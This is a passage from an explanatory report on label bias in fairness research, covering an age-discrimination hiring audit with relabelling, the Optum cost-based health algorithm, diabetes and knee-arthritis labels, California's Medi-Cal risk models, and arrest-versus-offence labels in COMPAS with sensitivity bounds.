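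Sariola and colleagues combined the two older groups. In the data they analyzed, employers called back 2,505 of 13,401 younger applicants (19%) and 3,587 of 25,532 older ones (14%). They trained models to predict callbacks from résumé contents, including age group, as a firm might if it wanted software to reproduce its staff's choices.

The audit study shows how many more callbacks older applicants should have had, but not which of them an employer rejected because of age. To estimate that, Sariola and colleagues used a "virtual twins" method. For an applicant with details x, the effect of being young is

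τ(x) = E[Y(1) | X = x] − E[Y(0) | X = x],

where Y(1) is the callback outcome if the applicant is younger and Y(0) the outcome if the applicant is older. Nobody can observe both outcomes for one résumé, so a model has to supply the missing one. The repair works as follows.

1. Train a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict callbacks from age and the other details.
2. For each résumé, predict the chance of a callback twice, once with the age set to younger and once with it set to older. The difference is the estimate of τ.
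3. Among younger applicants who got a callback, find the one with the largest estimate and change the label to "no callback".
4. Pick an older applicant without a callback, again using the estimates, and change the label to "callback".
5. Repeat the last two steps until both age groups have the same callback rate.

Based on the published totals, about 408 pairs of changes bring both groups to a callback rate of 15.6% and alter only about 2% of the labels.

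In step 4, the published algorithm picks the older applicant with the smallest estimate of τ. By the paper's definition, this is the applicant whom being younger would have helped least. But the stated aim is to change labels where age was decisive, which would mean picking the applicant with the largest estimate. This may be a mistake in the write-up. It would affect which applicants have their labels changed, but not how many.

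### A gap that changes sign

Many developers deal with unequal callback rates by resampling the training data. Sariola and colleagues did this by randomly deleting records of older applicants who got no callback until older and younger applicants had the same callback rate. This leaves the remaining labels unchanged, including those of older applicants whom employers rejected because of their age.

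The fairness measure was the false positive rate for younger applicants minus the rate for older ones. A false positive is a callback for someone whose label is "no callback", so a positive gap means the model is more lenient towards unsuccessful younger applicants than older ones. Each model selected the 16% of applicants with the highest scores, matching the callback rate in the original data, so that the models could be compared.

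| Callbacks used to train the random forest | Callbacks used to test it | False positive gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | +0.038 |
| Equalized by deleting applicants | Original | −0.031 |
| Equalized by deleting applicants | Repaired | +0.042 |
| Repaired | Repaired | +0.017 |

Judged against the original labels, the model appears to favour older applicants after callback rates are equalized, so the correction seems to have gone too far. Judged against the repaired labels, it still favours younger applicants, by slightly more than the untreated model seemed to. The gap on the repaired labels was larger, at +0.095, for a neural network trained on equalized rates.

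Repairing the labels changes the gap because some younger applicants whom the model selected lose their callback label and become false positives, while some older applicants whom it selected gain a callback label and stop being false positives. When Sariola and colleagues deleted older applicants with callbacks until the difference in callback rates was 10 percentage points, the same comparison gave −0.038 on the original labels and +0.133 on the repaired ones.

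The reported change in the gap, from −0.031 to +0.042, is hard to reconcile with the description of the method. That is a move of 0.073, but relabelling those 408 pairs would have moved the gap by at most about 0.055, even if the model had selected everyone in them. Either something besides the relabelling differed between the two tests, or the repair changed more labels than its description implies. Relabelling alone could still have changed the gap's sign, but only if the model had selected most of the people whose labels changed.

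The +0.017 in the last row also needs careful interpretation, because the same repair method produced both the training and test labels, which gives a model trained on those labels an advantage in the test. A fairer comparison would use test labels from another source.

The models also predicted callbacks poorly. For models trained on the original data, the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen applicant with a callback outranks one without, was 0.58 to 0.59, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. The models agreed with the employers about 78% of the time, while a program that rejected everybody would have agreed 84% of the time. Since most applicants get no callback, a model's agreement rate can be high even when it has learned little about how recruiters choose.

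This is one dataset, covering one kind of discrimination in four kinds of job. It can't measure how well anyone would have done the work, because the applicants did not exist. The repaired labels estimate what employers would have decided if they had ignored age. They still reflect any other prejudice the employers had, and any honest misjudgements about who would do the job well.

### Guesses about students whose results are known

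The student dataset that Defrance and colleagues used does include real outcomes. To build it, Lenders and Calders (2022, *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML*) took existing records of high-school students' backgrounds, habits and exam grades, then asked people to predict the grades from short profiles.

In the study described in *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination* (Lenders, 2024), participants saw eight student profiles on a page, each with a name that indicated the student's sex and eight of the more than 30 recorded details. Some first saw information suggesting that boys do worse in high school, which was meant to activate the stereotype. In an earlier pilot, some participants saw a profile presented as a boy's and others saw the same profile presented as a girl's. For some profiles, but not others, they predicted lower grades for the boy even without the priming.

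This unevenness is useful because simulated label bias often lacks it. Researchers often flip labels at random within a group, as in several experiments in the previous section, but Lenders objects that real discrimination also depends on a person's other characteristics. She adds that developers who simulate the bias themselves may build their repair method's assumptions into it, and so get results that are too optimistic.

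She argues that the exam can be treated as fair because every student could take it and teachers usually grade with a set scheme. Girls passed 84% of the time, only 3.5% more often than boys. Exam results are still an imperfect Y*, since some students had tutors or more support at home. The people who made the predictions had never met the students or seen their written work, so the predictions probably reflect less expertise than a recruiter's decisions.

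Methods for making models fairer rank differently on the two sets of labels. Lenders found that some methods balanced fairness and accuracy well on the human predictions but not on the exam results. Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues found the same problem in *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) when they compared their method with existing ones. Their method lets a developer write rules describing how the labels became biased, for instance that annotators marked a certain share of passing boys as failing. A neural network then learns to predict the unbiased label, and the rules convert its prediction into the biased label that appears in the training data.

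When scored against the exam results, this method beat the existing fairness methods on F1, a measure that combines positive predictive value with the true positive rate. The existing methods appeared better when scored against the biased human predictions, so a developer with only those predictions would have chosen the wrong method.

The comparison gave the new method an advantage, because Adriaensen and colleagues used the exam results to estimate how often the annotators had been wrong. An employer would need another source for that estimate. The researchers calculate that estimating one error rate to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, requires 184 people from the disadvantaged group who truly deserve a positive label and for whom both the true label and the human-assigned label are known. A large employer might have enough people, if it could observe the true label (Y*)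 at all.

### The expertise in past decisions

An admissions tutor or recruiter with twenty years' experience may notice things that no other record captures, and discarding their past decisions would discard that knowledge. As a small example, employers in the audit data consistently called back a larger share of applicants who listed Spanish, which is plausibly useful in a shop or an office. Based on the published totals, the repair would also leave about 98% of the callback labels unchanged.

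A program fitted to many people's decisions can make better decisions than those people. Suppose five assessors each make occasional slips, such as missing a good reference at the end of a long day. These slips have little pattern, so a rule fitted to all five assessors' decisions tends to average them out and keep what the assessors share. Franglen's hope for more consistency was reasonable in this respect. But the assessors at St George's also shared a prejudice, which averaging did not remove.

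The disagreement is therefore about whether anyone can separate the expertise from the prejudice. This was relatively easy with the audit data, because Neumark, Burn and Button had assigned age and Spanish skills independently. Among real applicants, age and language skills are not independent. Sariola and colleagues resampled the data so that 90% of younger applicants and 10% of older ones spoke Spanish. The gap for the neural network trained on equalized callback rates was then −0.11 on the original labels and +0.27 on the repaired ones.

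They present this as evidence of how misleading ordinary data can be. But their repair makes callback rates equal because the two groups were designed to be equally qualified, and that reason no longer holds once the younger group has far more Spanish speakers. If a shop needs Spanish speakers, some of the difference in callbacks reflects a sensible preference, and the repair would remove that part along with the discrimination. If the shop doesn't need them, the preference is a barrier mostly for older applicants. The shop's past callbacks look the same in both cases, so someone has to find out whether speaking Spanish helps people do the job.

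## What happens when a convenient record stands in for what is wanted?

Replacing past decisions with a proxy label, such as the cost of a patient's care, does not always remove the bias. The best-documented example comes from American health care, where many health systems run care management programs that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses, extra appointments and help coordinating treatment. The programs are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to find the patients likely to benefit most. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of these algorithms at a large academic hospital. They had its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all insured, from 2013 to 2015, along with their health records and insurance claims.

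The algorithm predicts a patient's total medical costs for the following year from a year of claims data, which includes age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs but not race. So the label Y is cost, while the intended quantity Y* is need for care. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the program. If a patient scored above the 55th percentile, the hospital asked their primary care doctor to consider enrolling them.

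### Two audits of the same score

Because Obermeyer and colleagues had both costs and health records, they could check the score against each.

| Yardstick | Patients compared | Black patients | White patients | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost in the following year | At the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 | 3% |
| Cost in the following year | In the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 | 4% |
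| Active chronic conditions | At the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 | 26.3% |

The score is close to calibrated across groups when checked against cost, but far off when checked against illness. A Black patient had to be considerably sicker than a white patient to reach the threshold for automatic enrollment. An auditor who had only the developer's label, cost, would have approved the algorithm.

Laboratory results were consistent with the count of conditions. Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia than white patients with the same score. Their level of HbA1c, a blood marker of diabetes severity, was 0.6 percentage points higher, a difference that earlier research links to about 30% higher mortality.

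### Why equal costs meant unequal illness

In the whole sample, Black patients had 58% more chronic conditions than white patients but cost only 12% more. Among patients with the same number of conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average. Among patients with the same specific conditions, the difference was $1,144.

Suppose, for simplicity, that each chronic condition adds $2,000 a year to a white patient's costs, and that Black patients cost $1,800 less than white patients at every level of illness. A white patient with four conditions then costs $8,000, and a Black patient with five costs $8,200. A model that predicts both costs correctly gives these patients almost the same score, although the Black patient is sicker. More data or a better algorithm would not fix this, because the cost predictions are already correct.

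Obermeyer and colleagues describe two kinds of explanation for the lower spending on Black patients. Even with insurance, poorer patients find it harder to get care, because they may lack transport or be unable to leave work or children. Race can also affect care directly, through doctors' prejudices or patients' distrust. In one trial they cite, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor. Black patients in the hospital's data had fewer outpatient visits than white patients but more emergency visits, and more of their costs came from emergency care and dialysis.

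Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, give a formal test for a label that is a consequence of the intended quantity, as cost is of illness. The label is unbiased if Y ⊥ A | Y*, meaning that among people who are equally ill, the label does not depend on their group. Cost fails this test because it is $1,801 lower for Black patients at the same level of illness. Mhasawade and colleagues also warn that fitting a separate model for each group can introduce unfairness when the label is biased. In the simplified example, a model given only the number of conditions would treat equally sick patients alike. If the developer added race, the model would learn the cost difference and lower Black patients' scores. The commercial algorithm didn't use race, but it did use past costs, which can carry the same difference.

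The count of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of health. It includes only conditions that a doctor has diagnosed, and Black patients had 4.3 outpatient visits a year compared with 4.9 for white patients. If fewer visits mean more missed diagnoses, the count understates Black patients' illness and the true gap at the threshold is larger than 26.3%. The count also gives mild and severe conditions equal weight. The laboratory results help with that problem, but they exist only for patients who were tested.

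### How many places did the label cost?

To estimate the effect on enrollment, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a correction. They replaced white patients just above the threshold with Black patients just below it whenever the Black patient had more chronic conditions, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of those who automatically qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

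The 46.5% figure measures the size of the disparity, not what a better algorithm would achieve. The swaps used conditions recorded during the year being predicted, which no developer could know in advance. They also replaced white patients only with Black patients, not with sicker white ones.

A second experiment shows more about what a developer could do. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data, without race, and changed only the label. One predicted total cost, another avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of chronic conditions that would flare up in the year. They then looked at the 3% of patients each model scored highest, among patients kept out of training.

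| Label used in training | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on the outcome it was trained to predict, but all three did reasonably well on the others. However, the Black share of the top group almost doubled between the first row and the last, a difference that a developer comparing only accuracy might miss. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice of label perhaps the most important decision in building a predictive algorithm. Developers often make that choice before anyone checks for fairness.

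### Did doctors correct the score?

The score alone didn't decide enrollment, since doctors could consider any patient above the 55th percentile. They might have noticed that some of their Black patients were sicker than their scores indicated.

Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had kept the number of patients from each score band the same but chosen them at random, the share would have been 18.3%. By the test Obermeyer and colleagues report, that difference could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each band would have raised the Black share to 26.9%.

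The doctors chose from a list already ranked by predicted cost, and the patients they enrolled were not especially sick either. Those patients had 3.3% of all the active chronic conditions in the sample. Choosing patients at random would have given 3.4%, and choosing them by predicted conditions would have given 6.4%. This isn't a clean test of doctors' judgement, because enrollment also depended on factors such as where a patient's doctor practised and whether the patient lived in a nursing home. But it gives little support to the common assurance that a human who reviews the scores will catch their errors.

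### The case for predicting cost

The developer had reasons for choosing cost. Care management programs exist partly to save money, and the patients with the highest future costs seem to offer the largest savings. Insurers record costs precisely for everyone they cover, while health has many dimensions and no single agreed measure. Cost was also the industry standard. The Society of Actuaries measured the accuracy of ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies built similar tools.

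KFF Health News' *Racial Bias In Hospitals* (2019) identifies the developer as Optum. According to NBC News' *Racial bias found in widely used health care algorithm*, the company responded that the researchers had confirmed its model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". That answer is enough for an insurer setting next year's budget, because the insurer wants to know cost, so Y = Y* and there is no label bias. But the same scores are biased when a hospital uses them to decide who needs a nurse.

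Even a hospital that cares only about savings has reason to reject total cost as the label. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that these programs increase spending on primary care and home care and save money mainly by preventing medical crises, so the relevant costs are the avoidable ones. The top group selected by the model trained on avoidable costs accounted for 21.5% of those costs, compared with 18.7% for the model trained on total cost. A larger share of that group was also Black, so on this measure the hospital would not have had to trade savings against fairness.

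Illness and avoidable cost are still stand-ins for what a hospital most wants to know, which is how much the program would help each patient. Health systems generally assume that the neediest patients benefit most, but this could be wrong if, for example, some very sick patients already receive all the care that could help them. Testing this assumption would require comparing similar patients with and without the program.

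### Diabetes: a diagnosis or a blood test

A doctor's diagnosis also depends on who sees a doctor, though it seems much closer to illness than a bill does. *Designing equitable algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) shows the effect with data on about 18,000 adults from a US national health survey. The survey recorded whether a doctor had ever diagnosed each person with diabetes and also included a blood test.

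The researchers trained a model to predict a doctor's diagnosis of diabetes from age, body mass index, and race or ethnicity. They then compared its scores with a broader label, which counted people as diabetic if they had either a diagnosis or a positive blood test. The scores were too low for every group, but the error was largest for Black, Asian and Hispanic people. The researchers assume that screening is worthwhile for anyone whose risk exceeds 1.5%, so someone whose true risk is 2% but whose score is 1% would not be screened, and might remain undiagnosed when a developer collects the next set of records.

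The evidence of bias here is that the blood test added more cases, relative to the scores, in some groups than in others. Scores that are too low for everyone are not evidence of bias, because the broader label adds people to those already diagnosed and so can only raise the measured rate of diabetes. Giving the model race and ethnicity could at most help it match the rate of diagnosis in each group.

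The blood test is the better measure because the survey offered it to everyone, whether or not they had a regular doctor. It makes sense to keep the diagnoses too, because treatment can bring a diabetic person's blood sugar back into the normal range. The combined label could still be biased if the blood marker is higher in one group at the same severity of disease, or if people who avoid doctors also avoid health surveys. Unlike missed diagnoses, though, neither problem follows automatically from unequal access to care.

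Few hospitals have such data, because they test only the patients a doctor decides to test. For developers who have only a biased label, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues describe a partial remedy, proposed by Zanger-Tishler and others, of leaving out some of the inputs. A model trained on cost can predict need more accurately if it uses only measures of current health and ignores demographics and past spending. Among equally healthy people, those details reflect access to care more than need.

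### Knee pain: the radiologist's grade or the patient's report

In the diabetes example, a laboratory measurement corrected a human judgement. Research on knee arthritis did the reverse, using patients' own reports to question an apparently objective grade.

Radiologists usually grade knee arthritis on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 to 4 and describes the damage visible on an X-ray. Black patients report more pain than other patients with the same grade. Earlier researchers often concluded that the extra pain came from outside the knee, for instance from stress. That conclusion assumes that the grade captures all the relevant damage. Obermeyer notes in *Algorithms Can Fight Bias* that the scale dates from 1957 and came from studies of coal miners in Lancashire, England.

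The convenient way to build an X-ray reader would be to train it on radiologists' grades, which hospitals store alongside the images. But a model that matched those grades perfectly would miss whatever the grading scale misses. Obermeyer and four colleagues instead trained a neural network to predict how much pain patients reported in each knee, on a scale of 0 to 100. They also trained it to predict the radiologists' grades as a secondary task. Their data covered 4,172 people who had knee arthritis or were at high risk of it, and they tested the network on 1,295 of these people, who were held out of training.

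Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse than other patients' on average. Comparing patients with the same radiologist's grade reduced the gap to 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for 9% of it. Comparing patients with the same network prediction reduced the gap to 6.1 points, so the prediction accounted for 43%. The network's only input was the X-ray, so the part of the gap its predictions accounted for must be associated with something visible in the image.

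The network may have partly relied on recognizing race from the image and predicting more pain for Black patients. That can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers found that its predictions still tracked pain among patients of the same race. They also retrained the network without any Black patients, which gives firmer evidence because it could not have learned that Black patients report more pain. It still accounted for roughly a fifth of the gap, 2.3 times as much as the radiologists' grades did. Networks trained on equally large but diverse samples accounted for about twice as much as the retrained network. The difference could come from learning to detect damage that is more common in Black patients, from using race as a shortcut, or from both.

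Reported pain is a better measure for some purposes because pain is what brings people to a doctor, and because it doesn't depend on a scale devised for a different population. But it is a flawed measure of damage to the knee, because people describe similar pain differently, and stress or depression can make pain worse. If these influences differ by race, pain fails the test that Mhasawade and colleagues propose. Restricting the network to X-rays limits the problem, because the network can then learn only the part of pain that relates to something in the image. Even so, its predictions accounted for only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the radiologists' grades.

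How knee damage is measured could affect who gets surgery. The researchers applied a rule that requires both severe pain and severe visible damage. When they replaced the radiologists' grade with the network's prediction, keeping the total number of knees classed as severe the same, the share of Black patients' knees that met the rule rose from 11% to 22%. The study did not track the results of surgery chosen this way, so it is unknown whether the additional patients would benefit from a knee replacement.

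### What developers and health systems have changed

Optum first responded to the 2019 findings by repeating the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients across the country. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The company and the researchers then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the rest of the algorithm the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

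That is strong evidence that the label caused most of the disparity, but weaker evidence that the new index measures need correctly, because health was both part of the new label and the standard used to judge it. Obermeyer and colleagues described adding such improvements to the product as a goal for future development.

The wider industry said little at first. Eight large health insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment for Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. New York's health and financial services departments wrote to Optum's parent company, UnitedHealth Group, according to a news report listed by the AI Incident Database. Milliman (2020), which sells competing risk models, used the study's definition of racial bias to test its own products.

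Checks for bias are now common in American hospitals. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports a government-funded survey in which 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Of those, 87% used it to identify high-risk outpatients for follow-up care, up from 78% a year earlier. Optum's score was used for this kind of task. About 74% of the hospitals using predictive AI checked at least some of their models for bias, and 57% checked all or most of them, up from 44% in 2023. But these percentages do not distinguish a check against cost from a check against illness, and Optum's score would have passed a check against cost.

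Comparing labels doesn't always take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) reports a method that used data from 1,024 patients, about 3% of those available, to identify the least biased of three labels (total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions). The method still requires that the alternative labels were recorded.

California has gone further and changed what its algorithm predicts. Its Department of Health Care Services (DHCS) built models for Medi-Cal, the state's public insurance program for people with low incomes. DHCS's *Risk Stratification, Segmentation, and Tiering Transparency Document* (2026) criticizes existing tools for focusing on cost and past use of care. The state's models for adults and children instead predict harmful health events, social problems such as unstable housing, and failure to receive care that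 a person probably needs. For example, they can flag someone who has no follow-up appointment after an emergency visit. According to DHCS's *About RSST*, the health plans that manage Medi-Cal patients' care must use the resulting risk tiers to prioritize outreach starting January 1, 2027.

A cost label makes a sick person who rarely sees a doctor look healthy. The California design addresses this problem by predicting missed care, so the missing visits can raise that person's risk tier. About 57% of the adults the models placed in the highest tier had at least one of the predicted outcomes within a year.

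DHCS also compared the models' performance across groups defined by race, language, sex and other characteristics. The design it chose met its standard for all but one group of adults and one group of children. DHCS attributes the exceptions to how it defined the outcomes, rather than to bias in the models. For instance, some measures of missed preventive care apply only to girls, and the children's models performed slightly worse for boys. But a definition that works less well for one group can itself be a source of label bias, as it was with cost.

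The models for adults and children use only insurance claims and enrollment records, without clinical records such as laboratory results. They can identify a person with diagnosed diabetes who has stopped getting treatment. But a person with undiagnosed diabetes has no diabetes claims, so the records cannot show that diabetes care is missing.

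## What can be concluded about fairness when arrests stand in for crimes?

A crime that never leads to an arrest is missing from police records, much as undiagnosed diabetes is missing from insurance claims. This affects the risk assessment tools that courts in most American states use when deciding on bail or sentences. The tools are meant to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime, but developers train and test them on whether police arrested the person again. The label Y is rearrest, and the intended quantity Y* is reoffending.

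*The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues, 2023) describes how police learn of an offence either from someone who reports it or by discovering it themselves, as they usually do with drug possession and drunk driving. The officer may then make an arrest, issue a fine or let the person go with a warning. Assaults therefore enter the records mainly through victims and witnesses, while drug possession enters them mainly through officers' choices about where to patrol and whom to search.

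Suppose two people each have a 40% chance of reoffending. If they reoffend, there is a 50% chance that police would arrest the first person and a 25% chance that they would arrest the second. Their overall chances of rearrest are therefore 20% and 10%. A tool that predicts rearrest perfectly gives the first person twice the score of the second, although they are equally likely to reoffend.

The evidence that this gap differs by race is strongest for drug offences. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) cites estimates, based on a national survey, that Black people account for 12.5% of illegal drug users but 29% of drug arrests. Black and white Americans are about equally likely to use marijuana illegally, but police arrest Black people for possessing it at about twice the rate of white people.

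### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument about fairness in these tools concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10. In 2016 ProPublica compared the scores of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their criminal records over the next two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts scores of 5 and above as higher risk. Among defendants with no new arrest, 45% of Black defendants but only 23% of white defendants had a higher-risk score. Among those with a new arrest, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had a low score. The developer, Northpointe, and other critics replied that a given score meant about the same thing for both races. Among defendants with higher-risk scores, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants had a new arrest. Both sides' figures were correct. Because 51% of Black defendants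 and 39% of white defendants had a new arrest, no tool that makes mistakes could have both equal error rates and equal predictive value across the two groups.

Both sides also used arrests to label recidivism. Northpointe's research had defined it as an arrest that led to fingerprinting and a charge, and ProPublica chose a new arrest within two years to match the company's user guide. So the false positives in ProPublica's analysis are people with a higher-risk score and no new arrest, some of whom may have committed new crimes. Northpointe's defence shows that the score predicts arrests about equally well for both races. Researchers still use this kind of label. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025), for example, measures recidivism on COMPAS data as the time from release to rearrest.

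According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the data also contained a processing mistake that raised the two-year recidivism rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake barely changed the false positive and false negative rates, but it affected predictive values. The calculations below use ProPublica's original counts.

### Adding hidden reoffenders to the table

Fogliato and colleagues asked how many unrecorded reoffenders it would take to overturn either side's conclusion. This sensitivity analysis works out how large an error would have to be to change a finding, without estimating how large the error is.

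They made two simplifying assumptions and called both implausible. The first is that police never arrest people for crimes they did not commit. The second is that Black defendants' records are correct, so only white defendants can be hidden reoffenders (people who reoffended without a new arrest). The second assumption is less extreme than it sounds, because the number of hidden reoffenders can be read as how much more hidden reoffending there is among white defendants than among Black defendants. The paper's supplement also shows how to do the analysis without this assumption.

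Let α<sub>0</sub> be the share of all white defendants who are hidden reoffenders with low scores, and α<sub>1</sub> the share who are hidden reoffenders with higher-risk scores. The total share of hidden reoffenders is α = α<sub>0</sub> + α<sub>1</sub>. The records put these people in the wrong row of the confusion matrix, and the adjusted matrix moves them to the correct one. In p<sub>00</sub>, p<sub>01</sub>, p<sub>10</sub> and p<sub>11</sub>, the first digit is 1 for people with a new arrest, and the second is 1 for people with a higher-risk score. The percentages come from ProPublica's counts of 2,454 white defendants.

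| White defendants | Low score | Higher-risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend | p<sub>00</sub> − α<sub>0</sub> = 46.4% − α<sub>0</sub> | p<sub>01</sub> − α<sub>1</sub> = 14.2% − α<sub>1</sub> |
| Reoffended | p<sub>10</sub> + α<sub>0</sub> = 18.8% + α<sub>0</sub> | p<sub>11</sub> + α<sub>1</sub> = 20.6% + α<sub>1</sub> |

The true false positive rate, FPR*, is the share of people in the top row who had a higher-risk score. The top row adds up to p<sub>00</sub> + p<sub>01</sub> − α, so

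FPR* = (p<sub>01</sub> − α<sub>1</sub>) / (p<sub>00</sub> + p<sub>01</sub> − α).

Once we fix α, the only unknown is α<sub>1</sub>, which lies somewhere between 0 and α. FPR* is lowest if every hidden reoffender had a higher-risk score (α<sub>1</sub> = α) and highest if none did (α<sub>1</sub> = 0). Therefore, as long as α is no larger than p<sub>00</sub> or p<sub>01</sub>,

(p<sub>01</sub> − α) / (p<sub>00</sub> + p<sub>01</sub> − α) ≤ FPR* ≤ p<sub>01</sub> / (p<sub>00</sub> + p<sub>01</sub> − α).

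The same reasoning gives bounds for the true false negative rate and the true positive predictive value:

p<sub>10</sub> / (p<sub>10</sub> + p<sub>11</sub> + α) ≤ FNR* ≤ (p<sub>10</sub> + α) / (p<sub>10</sub> + p<sub>11</sub> + α)

PPV ≤ PPV* ≤ (p<sub>11</sub> + α) / (p<sub>01</sub> + p<sub>11</sub>).

The predictive value can only rise, because hidden reoffenders with higher-risk scores are correct predictions that the records count as errors.

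### If both groups reoffended equally often

Some commentators attribute the gap in COMPAS's error rates to different rearrest rates. On that view, the gap should disappear if the two groups reoffended equally often. The difference in recorded rates is 12 percentage points, so Fogliato and colleagues set α to 0.12, which makes the true rates equal. Applying their bounds to ProPublica's counts gives the following ranges.

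| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants, recorded | White defendants, possible true values |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% | 5% to 29% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% | 37% to 60% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% | 59% to 94% |

Neither gap in the error rates can close, because the false positive rate for white defendants stays below 45% throughout its range and their false negative rate stays above 28%.

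Whether the gaps shrink or grow depends on the share of hidden reoffenders who had higher-risk scores. If the share is below 23%, the false positive gap shrinks but the false negative gap grows. If it is above 52%, the reverse happens. In between, both gaps grow. Fogliato and colleagues conclude that for most values of α<sub>1</sub> the disparities are larger than the recorded ones, but some of those values may be much more likely than others.

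A natural guess is that hidden reoffenders had the same mix of scores as the reoffenders police arrested. This is the constant-error case from the earlier worked example. White defendants' false negative rate then stays at 48%, but their false positive rate falls to 16% and their predictive value rises to 77%. Northpointe's defence would also fail, because a higher-risk score would mean a 77% chance of reoffending for a white defendant and 63% for a Black defendant.

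An α of 0.12 is a strong assumption. It means that 23% of white reoffenders avoided a new arrest while every Black reoffender was rearrested, or some equivalent difference if reoffenders in both groups avoided arrest.

### How few people it takes to break calibration

A much smaller number of hidden reoffenders is enough to overturn the finding that COMPAS is calibrated. A common test of calibration uses logistic regression to predict the outcome from the score and the defendant's race. Researchers call the score calibrated across groups if race has no statistically significant effect in this model, and COMPAS passed when the outcome was rearrest. Fogliato and colleagues repeated the test with hidden reoffenders added. At α = 0.04, about 98 of ProPublica's 2,454 white defendants, COMPAS fails for some arrangements of the hidden reoffenders across scores. At α = 0.07, about 172 defendants,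 it may fail for every arrangement.

A second test compares the groups' reoffending rates at each score. Twenty hidden reoffenders are enough to change its result if they all had a score of 8, where the recorded rates already differed most. When the researchers limited this clustering, it took 30. Passing either test only means that the data don't show a clear difference, so a few dozen people can change the result.

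Northpointe had also pointed out that COMPAS ranks defendants about equally well in both groups, with an AUC of around 0.69. With 5% hidden reoffenders, the true AUC for white defendants could be from 0.63 to 0.76. With 12%, it could be from 0.51 (hardly better than guessing) to 0.84.

Hidden reoffenders can also account for an apparent bias. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission reported that its risk tool seemed to overestimate the risk posed by white offenders. Fogliato and colleagues did not have the tool, so they built a similar one from the commission's data and found the same pattern. Among the 31,607 white offenders in their test data, 13,552 had a recorded reoffence. The score would appear calibrated if another 1,001 had reoffended without being recorded, which would be 6.9% of all white reoffenders.

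The 6.9% can't be compared directly with the COMPAS figures, which are shares of all white defendants. As shares of white reoffenders, the COMPAS thresholds of 4% and 7% become about 9% and 15%. By this measure, the finding of bias against white offenders in Pennsylvania is therefore somewhat more fragile than the finding of calibration in Florida. An official who lowered white offenders' scores to correct the apparent bias would widen the difference in how the courts treat the two groups, perhaps for no good reason.

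These calculations show how large an error would have to be for COMPAS to be miscalibrated or for Pennsylvania's tool to be fair. They don't show how large the error actually is, and the data can't settle that without further assumptions. In their supplement, Fogliato and colleagues tried two standard methods for estimating the share of reoffenders whom the records miss. One assumes that some defendants are certain to reoffend, and gave 12% to 18% for white defendants, depending on the model. The other assumes that a defendant's recorded details fully determine whether he or she reoffends, and gave about 55%. The researchers attribute the results to poor models and assumptions that are unlikely to hold.

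The bounds are also wide because they allow for extreme cases, such as every hidden reoffender having a high score. An analyst who knows something about the errors can narrow the bounds. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) builds such knowledge into a statistical model of how the proxy arises. An analyst who knows little can vary the model's assumptions and see how much the predictions change. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) applies sensitivity analysis to other problems, such as an agency's own policies affecting the outcome it predicts.

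### Are arrests for violent crime a better label?

Many researchers have responded to the problem by testing tools only on arrests for violent crimes. Police have less discretion over whether to arrest someone for robbery than for drug possession. The racial mix of violent offenders that victims describe in surveys also roughly matches the mix of people police arrest. And several studies found that police were less likely to make an arrest for a violent crime when the offender was Black, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that arrests exaggerate Black offending.

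*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) tested arrest as a proxy for violent offending, using about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded from 2007 to 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or white. The researchers calculated how often each type of offence led to an arrest.

| Offence | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
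|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 73% | 67% |
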